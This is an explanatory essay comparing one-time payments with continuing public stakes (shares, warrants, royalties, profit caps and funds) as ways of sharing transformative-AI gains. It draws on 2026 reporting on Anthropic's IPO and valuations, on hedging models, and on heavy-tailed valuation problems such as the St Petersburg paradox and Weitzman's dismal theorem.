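# Sharing the gains from transformative AI: a one-time payment or a continuing public stake

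## The question, the claims and an example

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. If a few firms build it and charge for its use, their owners could become extraordinarily rich, and politicians, researchers and some of the firms themselves have proposed that the public should receive part of the gain. Every proposal involves a choice between giving the public a fixed sum now and giving it a claim whose payment depends on how things turn out. Setting a fixed sum requires a valuation, an estimate of what the firm is worth, before anyone knows whether AI firms will end up worth little or will take in a large share of the world's income.

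Estimates of one company's value in the autumn of 2026 differed by more than a factor of ten. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the general public on November 18. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported an offer price of $83 a share and a first trade the next day at $111.50, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. In October the research firm New Constructs had said it might be worth as little as $144 billion. The morning after the debut, the shares traded at $91.24. At that price, Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) valued the company at $1.2 trillion on the shares then outstanding and at about $1.7 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares that the company may still have to issue. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped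 Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, reported that the stock was below its offer price by November 24. If a government had agreed to take a tenth of Anthropic's value in cash, it would have collected about $14 billion on New Constructs' figure and more than $200 billion on the opening trade.

Valuers disagree this much partly because most of the value lies far in the future. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, starts from the prices announced in private funding rounds that year, $852 billion for OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and $965 billion for Anthropic, and solves for the yearly revenue each company would need ten years later to justify them. If investors demand a return of 15% a year and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, the two together need $2.79 trillion a year. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, they need $733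 billion, roughly a quarter as much. Nobody can yet say which pair of assumptions is closer to the truth. In the first case, about three quarters of the calculated value comes from cash the companies would earn after the tenth year.

In 2026 politicians in Washington proposed public shareholdings, taxes and funds to share the gains from AI. Bernie Sanders's Senate office announced a bill to move shares in the largest AI companies into a public fund (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that the president and OpenAI's chief executive also favored some form of public ownership. Senator Mark Kelly proposed tech taxes to pay for a separate fund, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Osmonbekov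 (2026) described a proposed excise tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

Advocates give four grounds for a public claim. First, where a lab began as a charity, as OpenAI did, the public already has an interest in assets that the law reserves for charitable purposes. Second, developers train their models on other people's work, and *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes sharing the profits as a way to acknowledge the labor and creativity behind it. Third, public money paid for research that the firms use, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls "public risk, private reward" and compares with medicines that began with public grants. Fourth, the public bears risks and costs, including lost jobs and the burdens of data centers. *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for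 the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*, a critique in Tech Policy Press, argues that the data center burdens fall most directly on underserved communities.

The four grounds support different kinds of claims. A charity's interest is property, so in principle the charity should end up with the fair market value of whatever it gives up, which is the price that an informed and willing buyer and seller would agree on. Training data and research grants look more like an early investor's contribution, except that nobody agreed on terms. A skeptic can reply that people who publish knowledge for anyone to use have given it away, and that the public already collects its return through ordinary taxes and better products. Costs need not follow the firm's profits, since a data center strains the local power supply whether or not its owner does well. But job losses would probably be worst in the outcomes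 where AI firms do best, which is a reason to want a claim that pays most in those outcomes.

It is also unclear who "the public" is. Sanders's bill would pay Americans, but Seger and colleagues say one aim of sharing AI profits is to avoid widening the gap between the nations that lead in AI and those that lag. The people whose writing and pictures were used as training data live in both groups of nations.

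### Five kinds of claim

A one-time payment is a fixed sum, set by a valuation today, that ends the public's claim. Selling a house works the same way. The seller keeps the price, but the buyer gets the gain if the city later announces a new railway station nearby and bears the loss if the roof falls in.

The remaining four are continuing stakes, whose payouts depend on how well the firm or the industry later does. The most familiar is equity, or shares, a proportional claim on what is left after the firm has met all other claims. Someone who owns a tenth of a café has a right to a tenth of whatever remains once the café has paid its staff, suppliers, landlord and bank, and to a tenth of the proceeds if the owners sell it. In a bad year that may be nothing, but the shareholder does not have to put in more money. If the café raises money by issuing new shares to somebody else, the first holder's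 percentage falls, which is called dilution. Whether this harms the first holder depends on the price the newcomer pays, because the café now also has that money.

A warrant is a right to receive or buy newly issued shares later on terms fixed now. It resembles a lease that lets the tenant buy the apartment within five years at a price stated in the contract. If the apartment becomes worth more than that price, the tenant can buy it and gain the difference; otherwise, the tenant can decline and lose only what the right cost. A claim's trigger is the price, profit or value at which it starts to pay, which in the lease is the contract price. Unlike the landlord, who sells an existing apartment, the company creates new shares to honor a warrant, so the existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution.

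A royalty gives its holder a share of revenue or output whether or not the firm makes a profit. A novelist who gets 10% of the cover price earns money on every copy sold, even if the publisher loses money on the book. Revenue is counted before costs are subtracted, so managers have fewer ways to understate it than they have with profit. But a royalty is a burden on a struggling firm, which owes it even when it is losing money.

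A profit cap limits investors' returns and gives everything above the limit to another party. For example, a neighbor might put $10,000 into a village cinema and agree to take out at most $20,000, with any further profit going to the village school. The school may wait for years and receive nothing. If the cinema becomes a great success, the neighbor still gets only $20,000 and the school gets all the profit after that, however large.

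A government can use taxes to obtain more than one of the claims on this list without the firm's agreement. A tax on sales provides income like a royalty, and a tax that the firm must pay in stock gives the government shares.

A sovereign wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund that holds assets and pays out under a rule. It is a way to hold claims such as shares or royalties, though people often mention it alongside them as if it were a sixth option. Setting up a fund doesn't settle what goes into it. In Sanders's bill the claim is shares, and the government holds them in the fund. The Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 had no settled source of money. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes a passage in which policymakers and AI companies were to work out together how to "seed" it. The fund could then invest both in companies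 that build AI and in companies that adopt it.

That breadth would matter if the labs earned little profit. Peterson notes that the developers of a highly productive technology may fail to capture the returns, because firms that control factories or distribution networks can take some of the profit instead. A stake in the labs alone could then pay little even if AI made the world much richer. A government could also accept a one-time payment and have a fund invest it. The public would have no further claim on the firm that paid, but would own a continuing stake in whatever the fund bought.

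How much the fund pays out, and when, is a separate decision from what it holds. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares several taxes on an automated economy in a computer model. Returning the proceeds to citizens gave the lowest inequality but built no public saving, while putting them in a fund built up public ownership but reduced inequality less in the near term. The choice between these outcomes is political, whether the money comes from a tax, a royalty or a block of shares.

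### A firm with four possible outcomes

Comparing the claims on equal terms requires two more definitions. A claim's payoff is the list of amounts it pays, one for each possible outcome. Its expected value is the average of those amounts, weighted by probability. A ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has an expected value of $50, although it never pays exactly that amount.

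The example is an imaginary AI firm, with all amounts in billions of dollars. The firm's value is the total its owners will get from it over its life. Its lifetime revenue is the total its customers will pay it, and costs and taxes account for the difference between the two. Four things can happen to the firm.

| Outcome | Probability | Value of the firm | Lifetime revenue | Probability × value |
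| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | 60% | 50 | 400 | 30 |
| Ordinary success | 30% | 500 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Great success | 9% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 180 |
| Extreme success | 1% | 14,000 | 19,000 | 140 |
| Expected value | | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The firm's expected value is 500, and 140 of that comes from extreme success, which has a one in a hundred chance. By far the most likely result is failure, in which the firm is worth 50. The numbers are invented and are not a forecast, but extreme success is less far-fetched than it may look. The firm's lifetime revenue in that case, 19,000, is about fourteen years of revenue at the level OpenAI would need in its tenth year under the more demanding of Peterson's two sets of assumptions.

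To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores interest, so a dollar in twenty years counts as much as a dollar today. Its values are therefore not directly comparable with stock prices, because investors value later money less. The example also ignores risk aversion, the preference most people have for a sure $50 over a coin toss between $100 and nothing.

Each claim in the comparison has an expected value of 50, a tenth of the firm's. A one-time payment provides 50 whatever happens. A 10% shareholding, if undiluted, pays 5 in failure, 50 in ordinary success, 200 in great success and 1,400 in extreme success. Weighted by probability, these amounts are 3, 15, 18 and 14, which add up to 50. A 5% royalty also has an expected value of 50, because expected lifetime revenue is 1,000. The parties can set a warrant's trigger or a profit cap's limit so that its expected value is 50 too.

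The claims pay the same on average but differ across outcomes. In the 60% of cases where the firm fails, the public has 45 more with the one-time payment than with the shares. In ordinary success it has the same amount either way. In the remaining 10% of cases the shares pay more, by 150 in great success and 1,350 in extreme success.

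## When a fair payment today equals a lasting stake

The best argument for a one-time payment is that the public can turn it into a stake. Suppose the imaginary firm pays the public 50 in cash, and the public uses it to buy newly issued shares. The firm has its cash back and is still worth 500 on average, and the public owns a tenth of it. In every outcome, the public then receives exactly what it would have received if the firm had given it shares at the start. The exchange also works in reverse, because a public that receives shares and wants certainty can sell them for 50. If so, politicians should debate the size of the payment and treat its form as a technical detail.

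The argument needs four premises:

1. The price is fair, so that the payment equals what a tenth of the firm costs to buy.
2. Somebody is willing to sell the shares, and enough of them.
3. The public is free to buy them.
4. Nobody spends the money on something else first.

If all four hold, the form of payment makes no difference to the public's wealth. (Shares may also carry votes, which matter for control of the firm.)

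### Whether the public could really buy the stake

Even a badly wrong price doesn't hurt the public if it can buy shares at the same price used to set its payment. Suppose every investor mistakenly believes that the firm is worth 300. The public receives 30 for its tenth and can use that money to buy a tenth of the firm. But if it receives 30 when a tenth costs 50, it can buy only 6%, and in extreme success it collects 840 instead of 1,400.

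AI companies' prices move fast enough for this to matter. Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In November the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). A government that had taken a tenth of the May valuation in cash and held it until the public offering could then have bought about 6.4% of the company. New shares would also have diluted a 10% stake bought in May, but by much less. Even around the offering, investors who bought at the first trade got about a quarter fewer shares for their money than those who bought at the offer price the day before.

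A firm's insiders also know things that an outside valuer does not, such as how the next model is performing and which customers are about to leave. Suppose the managers of the imaginary firm learn that it will not fail. If the other three outcomes keep their relative odds, the firm's expected value rises from 500 to 1,175, and a tenth is worth about 118. Outsiders still think a tenth is worth 50, so managers who can choose the form of payment will prefer to pay cash. If they had learned that the firm was certain to fail, they would have offered shares, which would be worth 5. Because of this problem, which economists call adverse selection, a firm's eagerness to settle in cash is some evidence that the price is too low. The problem is a particular danger when a nonprofit's own managers are among the people buying the nonprofit. A stake protects the public here because its payments depend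 on what happens to the firm, so nobody has to value the firm correctly in advance.

Most people could not buy Anthropic shares until November 2026. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale*, wrote that the public offering gave individual investors their first access to frontier AI. Savers who use index funds, which buy every stock on a list, have to wait longer. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected such funds to bring the shares into Americans' 401(k) retirement accounts over time. Funds that track the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, cannot hold the stock before late 2027, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion*. The index admits only companies whose shares have traded for twelve months, and Anthropic's losses also count against its admission.

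The number of shares on offer was also limited. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, for a total of $93.5 billion. A tenth of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation would have cost $150 billion, more than the whole public offering, and a government's orders for that much would have pushed up the price. The government could have asked the company for a private sale, but the company could have refused or set the terms.

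### Who already owns a share

Some large institutions that invest for the public were able to buy into Anthropic before its public offering. Hornstein pointed out in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans already stood to gain while politicians and AI executives were still floating plans for a national fund. North Carolina was one of the states that stood to gain, according to WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also held a stake, and EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported that it planned to keep it.

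The clearest figures come from PKA, a Danish pension fund for about 370,000 nurses, midwives, social workers and others, which first bought into Anthropic two or three years before the offering. B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026) reported that PKA began with a few million kroner and over time invested a total somewhere in the hundreds of millions. At the close of the first trading day, the stake was worth over 2 billion kroner more than PKA had paid. That is an excellent return, but it comes to only about 5,400 kroner per member, or 0.4% of the roughly 500 billion kroner that PKA manages. A prudent pension fund keeps its investments in young companies small, so even a very successful one changes its members' pensions very little.

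American public pension funds have far more money in AI than this, though mostly in older companies. Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'* reports an estimate by the Equable Institute, a pension research group, that the 25 largest funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related firms. CalPERS, which covers California's public employees, had $65.2 billion, or 10.4% of its assets, and Colorado's fund had 18.7% of its assets in these firms. About 85% of the money was in fifteen companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and Tesla but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The estimate overstates AI holdings by counting all of Apple as an AI investment, but it also leaves some out because it does not fully count shares in private companies.

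These holdings belong to public employees, who are a minority of the public. Where a plan promises fixed pensions, as most American state plans do, a windfall mainly lets the state contribute less in later years, so much of the gain goes to taxpayers. People who have no pension and pay little tax get almost nothing.

If a government receives the money directly, the law may bar its treasury from holding stock in a single company, and officials who regulate AI labs may not want to own stock in them. If it divides the money among its citizens instead, the sums are small. Fifty billion dollars is about $147 for each of 340 million Americans, and a family behind on its rent will sensibly use the money for rent.

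Legislators with a deficit to close face similar pressure to spend a cash payment. Spending it on clinics or schools may do more good than holding shares would. But once the money is gone, the public has no claim on the AI firm's success and no money to buy one. Taking payment in shares doesn't guarantee saving, since a government can sell them and spend the proceeds, but it would first have to decide to sell.

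### Claims that pay when wages fall

The comparison so far has treated a dollar as worth the same in every outcome. That may be wrong for someone who lives on wages, since job losses could be worst in the outcomes where the labs do best. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a real risk of getting stuck in an economy of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality" with lasting job losses. A claim that pays in that economy is a hedge, meaning it gains when its owner loses elsewhere. Fire insurance is a hedge, and people buy it although on average it pays out less than it costs.

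*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) puts the idea into a model of share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest. In the model, total consumption grows by 2% a year, and a typical household gets a share of it. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity. Total consumption then rises by half, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it did before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous size, while other companies' grow to only 1.2 times.

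Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is c^−γ, where c is the household's consumption relative to its earlier level and γ measures its aversion to risk. Chen sets γ at 4, so if consumption falls to 0.75, an extra dollar is worth 0.75^−4, or about 3.2, times as much as before. Investors in the model therefore pay extra for AI stocks. If the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year, AI stocks sell for 15.5 times their yearly dividends and other stocks for 11.1 times. At 1% a year, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. If one singularity in five causes human extinction, the AI figure drops to 20.5, because dividends are worthless if no one is alive to receive them.

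These results depend on the numbers Chen chose, especially the halving of the household's share. Chen compares the model with the rise of the technology-heavy Nasdaq relative to the broader market, but concedes that the match is imperfect and that growing earnings explain part of the rise. The model shows how large a hedging premium could be, but not that today's prices contain one.

The table applies the same formula to the imaginary firm. It gives the value to a household of 50 in cash, saved until the outcome is known, and of a 10% stake. The cases differ only in what happens to household consumption in extreme success.

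| Household consumption in extreme success | Value of an extra dollar there | 50 in cash | 10% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by a quarter | 3.2 | 51 | 80 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Doubles | 0.06 | 50 | 37 |

The choice between the stake and cash depends on what happens to ordinary people when AI firms do best. If their consumption falls, the stake is worth far more than its expected value of 50. If their consumption rises too, most of the stake's extra money arrives when they need it least, and cash is better. People who expect AI to make everybody richer have less reason to want the public to hold AI shares, at least as insurance.

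If the public could buy shares freely, it could use cash to arrange this hedge, so the argument does not by itself refute the case for a one-time payment. But it makes that case's premises harder to satisfy. If investors have already bid up AI stocks as insurance, a tenth of the firm costs more than 50, and a payment based on expected value buys less than a tenth. The people with the most to lose are also the least likely to buy, because they live on wages and have little to invest. In Chen's model, the public cannot buy private shares. Founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry, and some of the eventual winners may not exist yet, so nobody can buy shares in them, a point Chen takes from a 2012 model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas.

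Chen also argues that households that cannot hedge and are sufficiently averse to risk will accept a permanent loss of income to stop AI development, even when they are more likely to gain from it than to lose. If they could buy a full hedge, they would let it go ahead. Chen warns in the preface that the proof is wrong as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction. With that correction, the result gives the labs a selfish reason to want the public to own part of them.

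A tenth of one firm would provide little insurance, however. Even if the firm were extremely successful, the stake would pay $1,400 billion once, or about $4,100 for each American. A worker whose $60,000 salary fell by a quarter would lose $15,000 every year. To replace lost wages, the public would need a much larger claim, or claims on many firms.

One way to enlarge the claim is to let it grow with the firm. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and receive a further 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company's value rose from a baseline of 100 to 150, the fund's holding would rise from 5 (5% of 100) to 10.5 (7% of 150). Anthropic said the fund might address disruption to workers, among other problems, possibly by paying those affected directly.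 But the board decides whether to grant the extra shares, and the company owns the fund, so workers would have no right to the money.

Chen's alternative is for the government to tax the winners after the singularity. In a very large singularity, where total consumption rises tenfold and the household's share falls to a twentieth, the household ends up with half of what it had. A 30% tax on AI owners would raise that to 3.5 times what it had, even if the government wasted 27% of the money. In the smaller singularity described above, the same tax and rate of waste would leave the household only about 5% better off than before. Unlike a block of shares, such a tax also reaches firms that do not exist yet. Its weakness is that a future legislature has to collect it from owners who will by then be extremely rich, and Chen suggests designing it in advance. Amodei also mentions taxes on the relevant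 companies, or a higher capital gains tax, as ways to pay for income support.

### If competition takes the profit

AI shares hedge against falling wages only if AI companies keep the profits. As Peterson notes, they may not, and competition is one reason. If several labs sell nearly the same service, each has to cut its price toward the cost of running the models, and the gains go to customers, chipmakers or the owners of the land and power that data centers need. AI could then replace many workers while the labs earn very little.

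The main evidence for this worry is how closely open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow the best commercial ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the leading one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The research group Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity, six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A lab whose product faces a free rival within months has little time to charge high prices. But customers may still pay well for the newest model, and a lead of a few months could be worth a great deal if AI speeds up AI research. It is hard to say which effect will be stronger, though the investors who bought into Anthropic at a $1.5 trillion valuation evidently expected the labs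 to stay ahead.

Suppose that in half of the extreme cases in the example, competition leaves the firm worth only 50 despite the boom, while household consumption still falls by a quarter. The stake's expected value is now 43, and so is the fair cash payment. The household values the stake at about 58 and the cash at about 44, so the stake's advantage has dropped from 29 to 14. In half of the outcomes the household wanted to insure against, the stake pays very little.

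A broader holding would help. The pension funds' AI investments include Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron, which sell chips to every lab, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which rent out computing power. The funds would therefore receive some of the profit if it moved from the labs to their suppliers. A land tax would be a better way to share any profit that went to landowners, since these investments would miss it.

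The public needs no claim on gains that go to users, because it gets them as lower prices. This weakens the objection, since people would need the hedge less if competition were fierce. But that is true only for people who still have an income. Cheap legal advice and software do little for a laid-off worker whose largest bill is rent.

### The case for cash now

Some needs cannot wait for a stake to pay. If AI is already costing people their jobs, money for wage insurance or retraining is worth most in the next few years, and shares may pay no dividends for a decade. Shares can also be hard to sell when the money is needed. Many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of theirs until the spring after the offering, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A government could borrow against a stake, but lenders would want a discount for the risk that it turned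 out to be worthless. Cash can also be hard to spend well. Kumar Garg, whose organization Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A government that takes cash for urgent needs would therefore benefit from knowing in advance what it will buy.

Cash also lets the public spread its risk. The government already has a claim on AI profits through corporate taxes, and public pension funds have hundreds of billions of dollars in the sector. A large stake in one lab adds to this exposure. If AI stocks collapsed, tax receipts, pension assets and the stake would all fall. With cash, the government can buy assets that depend little on AI, much as oil-producing countries invest oil revenue in shares and bonds from around the world.

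A payment today also offers certainty, which matters most if the firm fails, the most likely outcome. Pledges at Anthropic show how hard it is to plan around shares. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offering price. The same shares were worth about $150 billion at the first trade and less than $112 billion five days later.

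## Extreme outcomes and the limits of valuation

A tenth of the imaginary firm is worth 50 only if extreme success has a one in a hundred chance. No AI firm has ever reached that outcome, but anyone who sets a one-time payment still has to put a price on it.

The difficulty comes from heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large outcomes make up much of its average. Wealth is an example. If the richest person alive walks into a room of a thousand people, the average wealth in the room rises by hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody else is any richer. Height doesn't have a heavy tail, so the tallest person alive would raise the room's average height by less than a millimeter.

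### The Pareto law

The simplest formula for a heavy tail is the Pareto law, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. It gives the probability that an uncertain amount X turns out larger than some figure x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible amount, and the exponent a sets how fast large outcomes become rare. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If m is $1 billion, the chance of more than $10 billion is 1 in 100 when a is 2 and 1 in 10 when a is 1.

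For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and tail exponent a, the mean is a·m/(a−1) when a is greater than 1, and the top 1% of outcomes contribute a share of 0.01^(1−1/a) to it. The mean grows without limit as a falls toward 1. When a is 1 or below, there is no finite mean, because including ever larger outcomes keeps raising the average without limit.

| Exponent a | Median outcome | Mean | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
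| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4m | 2m | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6m | 3m | 22% |
| 1.2 | 1.8m | 6m | 46% |
| 1.1 | 1.9m | 11m | 66% |
| 1.05 | 1.9m | 21m | 80% |
| 1 | 2m | none | – |

When the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.05, the median outcome hardly changes, but the mean rises sevenfold. Someone who studied only typical firms would therefore see almost no difference between two industries whose average firm values differed by a factor of seven.

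Even good data can leave the mean very uncertain. Suppose a valuer had complete histories of 100 comparable firms and estimated the exponent at 1.2. The standard error of the usual estimate is a divided by the square root of the number of firms, or 0.12 here, so the true exponent could easily lie anywhere from 0.96 to 1.44. The mean is 3.3m if the exponent is 1.44 and does not exist if it is 0.96.

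The imaginary firm has the same problem, even with only four possible outcomes. If its chance of failure falls from 60% to 59% and its chance of extreme success rises from 1% to 2%, its expected value rises from 500 to about 640, and the fair payment for a tenth of it rises from 50 to about 64. A valuer would need to know the final outcomes of roughly 800 similar firms to distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance with ordinary statistical confidence. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, none has reached its final outcome, and their outcomes are not independent, because a breakthrough or a crash would affect them all.

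### How valuers work in practice

Valuers use methods that work well for firms whose future resembles their past. They do not usually state a probability of extreme success, and each method's assumption about extreme outcomes is hard to see.

The standard valuation method is discounted cash flow. The valuer forecasts the cash a firm will produce each year, shrinks later amounts by a yearly discount rate, and adds a "terminal value" for everything after the forecast ends. Peterson ran this calculation backward to find the revenue that would justify the labs' prices, then tested which assumptions mattered. The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was projecting a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Including those losses raised the yearly revenue OpenAI would need in year ten by 24%, while halving the terminal value raised it by 64%. Analysts have some evidence about the next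 five years of losses, but almost none about the terminal value.

A single forecast also leaves out unlikely but enormous outcomes. Valuers often allow for failure by raising the discount rate, which cuts most deeply into distant cash, where extreme success would show up. Cutting the rate from 15% to 10%, with nothing else changed, lowered the revenue Peterson calculated for OpenAI from $1.32 trillion a year to $571 billion. More careful valuers model several scenarios. A valuer who gave the imaginary firm a 60% chance of failure, a 30% chance of ordinary success and a 10% chance of great success would value it at 380. That valuation looks careful, but it is 24% below the expected value because it omits extreme success.

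Valuers also use comparable firms, dividing another company's price by its revenue and applying that ratio to the firm they are valuing. In Peterson's figures, OpenAI's March 2026 price was 35.5 times its annualized revenue, and Anthropic's May price was at most about 20.5 times. At Anthropic's ratio, OpenAI would have been worth about $490 billion instead of $852 billion. At OpenAI's ratio, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.7 trillion instead of $965 billion. Peterson warns that the two ratios are only rough, partly because the companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Even with perfect accounts, each ratio would still depend on investors' beliefs about that company's chance of extreme success, which may be wrong.

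Another shortcut is to multiply the price per share in the last funding round by the total number of shares. The buyers in such rounds usually get preferred shares, which carry protections that ordinary shares lack. Suppose an investor in the imaginary firm may take either a tenth of its value or the first 50, whichever is more. If the firm fails, the investor gets 50 rather than 5. The expected value of this claim is 77, so multiplying by ten would value the firm at 770 when it is worth 500. The excess comes from the protection against failure, not from the tail. Peterson adds that some investors also sell computing services to the labs, so they may gain from those sales as well as from their shares, and might pay more than a purely financial investor would.

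Option models, which valuers use for warrants and for shares with special terms, start from an agreed value for the whole firm and spread it over possible futures. The spread depends on volatility, a measure of how much the value swings from year to year. A private firm has no daily share price to measure this from, so valuers usually take the figure from listed companies. The common version of these models assumes that the logarithm of the firm's value follows a bell curve. If the imaginary firm's value swings by 60% a year for five years, this version gives about a 1 in 1,240 chance of ending above 14,000. With swings of 80%, the chance is about 1 in 340. Both chances are much smaller than the 1 in 100 chance of 14,000 in the table of four outcomes.

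### Growth stocks and the St Petersburg game

Economists have long known that valuation can break down when growth is fast. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a game in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If that takes n flips, the prize is $2^n. The $2 prize has a probability of one half, so it adds $1 to the expected value. The $4 prize has a probability of one quarter and adds another $1, as does every larger prize. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay $100 to play. The prizes almost exactly follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.

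In 1957 the economist David Durand compared this game to the price of a growth stock. The usual formula for a share whose dividends grow steadily is P/D = 1/(r − g), where P is the price, D is next year's dividend, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. If r is 10%, the share is worth 20 times its dividend when g is 5% and 100 times when g is 9%. When g is 10% or more, each future year adds at least as much to the price as the one before, just as each extra flip adds a dollar, so the calculated price is infinite. Graham (1957) quoted Durand's conclusion that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution".

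Uncertainty about growth makes the matter worse, and it always raises the valuation. Pastor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, consider a stock that sells for 50 times its dividend when the discount rate is 20%. If investors know the growth rate, it has to be 18% to justify that price. If they instead consider every rate within a certain range equally likely, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough. At a known growth rate of 13.06%, the stock would be worth only about 14 times its dividend. The rest of the price comes from uncertainty, because unexpectedly high growth adds more to the value than an equally large shortfall takes away.

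In the same example, the stock's value depends heavily on the top of the range of growth rates, which runs from about 6.1% to just under 20%. If the range stopped at 19%, the stock would be worth about 20 times its dividend instead of 50. An investor would have to know whether a company could grow at 19.9% a year forever or only at 19%, which nobody can know.

Pastor and Veronesi built a fuller model for companies that pay no dividends and applied it to the Nasdaq index on March 10, 2000, when it peaked at 5,048.62. By October 2002 it stood at 1,114. They estimated how uncertain about future profits investors must have been for the peak prices to make sense, and found that level high but plausible. Because one could justify any price by assuming enough uncertainty, they also checked whether prices were as volatile as that much uncertainty should make them, and Nasdaq stocks were. They argue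 only that the crash does not prove investors were foolish, not that investors were fully rational. Schwartz and Moon had tried to justify Amazon's price in this way in 2000, but their model needed larger price swings than the stock had shown.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applied this line of work to AI stocks and predicted that their prices will fall relative to earnings as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer. If so, a later fall in AI stocks would not show that a government had overpaid for them, nor would a later rise show that it had accepted too little cash, because prices are expected to move as uncertainty resolves.

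### The dismal theorem

The trouble so far has been that the answer depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that in some cases there is no finite answer at all. The argument goes as follows:

1. Let Y be the logarithm of people's future consumption, relative to today's. An extra unit of future consumption is then worth an amount proportional to e^(−ηY), which is the earlier formula for the value of an extra dollar, c^−γ, with η in place of γ.
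2. If Y follows a bell curve whose width is known, the average of this amount is finite. Economists have used that result in thousands of papers.
3. In reality nobody knows the width. People estimate it from a limited number of observations, and their uncertainty about it fattens the tails of their forecast. The bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, in which the probability of very bad outcomes falls only as a power of their size.
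4. The value of the extra unit grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. Exponential growth eventually beats any power, so the average is infinite.

No finite number of observations fixes this. Weitzman called the result the "dismal theorem". It concerns disasters, but steps 2 to 4 apply equally to gains. If the logarithm of a firm's future value follows a bell curve of unknown width, and a valuer estimates the width in the same way, the firm's expected value in dollars is infinite.

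That does not make a share of the firm infinitely valuable to the public. An extra dollar is worth little to people who are already rich, so extremely good outcomes count for much less than extremely bad ones. Weitzman's estimation problem also applies here. There is little data on events that have hardly ever happened, so anyone valuing them has to rely on prior assumptions.

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that tails can matter a great deal but thought Weitzman's result too sweeping. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) distinguishes two ways for a tail to dominate. Officials deciding how far from a fault line to allow building might first consider earthquakes that strike at least once a century on average, then those that strike once a millennium, and so on. Under "weak" dominance, the rare earthquakes substantially change the required distance,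 but it eventually settles. Under "strong" dominance, the distance keeps growing without limit, from 200 meters to 400, then 1,000, and so on.

Nordhaus shows that a heavy tail produces strong dominance only if it is heavy enough relative to people's dislike of risk. Weitzman's theorem also assumes that zero consumption is infinitely bad, which would oblige humanity to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also concludes that the historical record of economic collapses does not have a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply. Weitzman had himself proposed a limit, based on how much people would pay to avoid a catastrophe that ended civilization, and conceded that the results then depend on the figure chosen.

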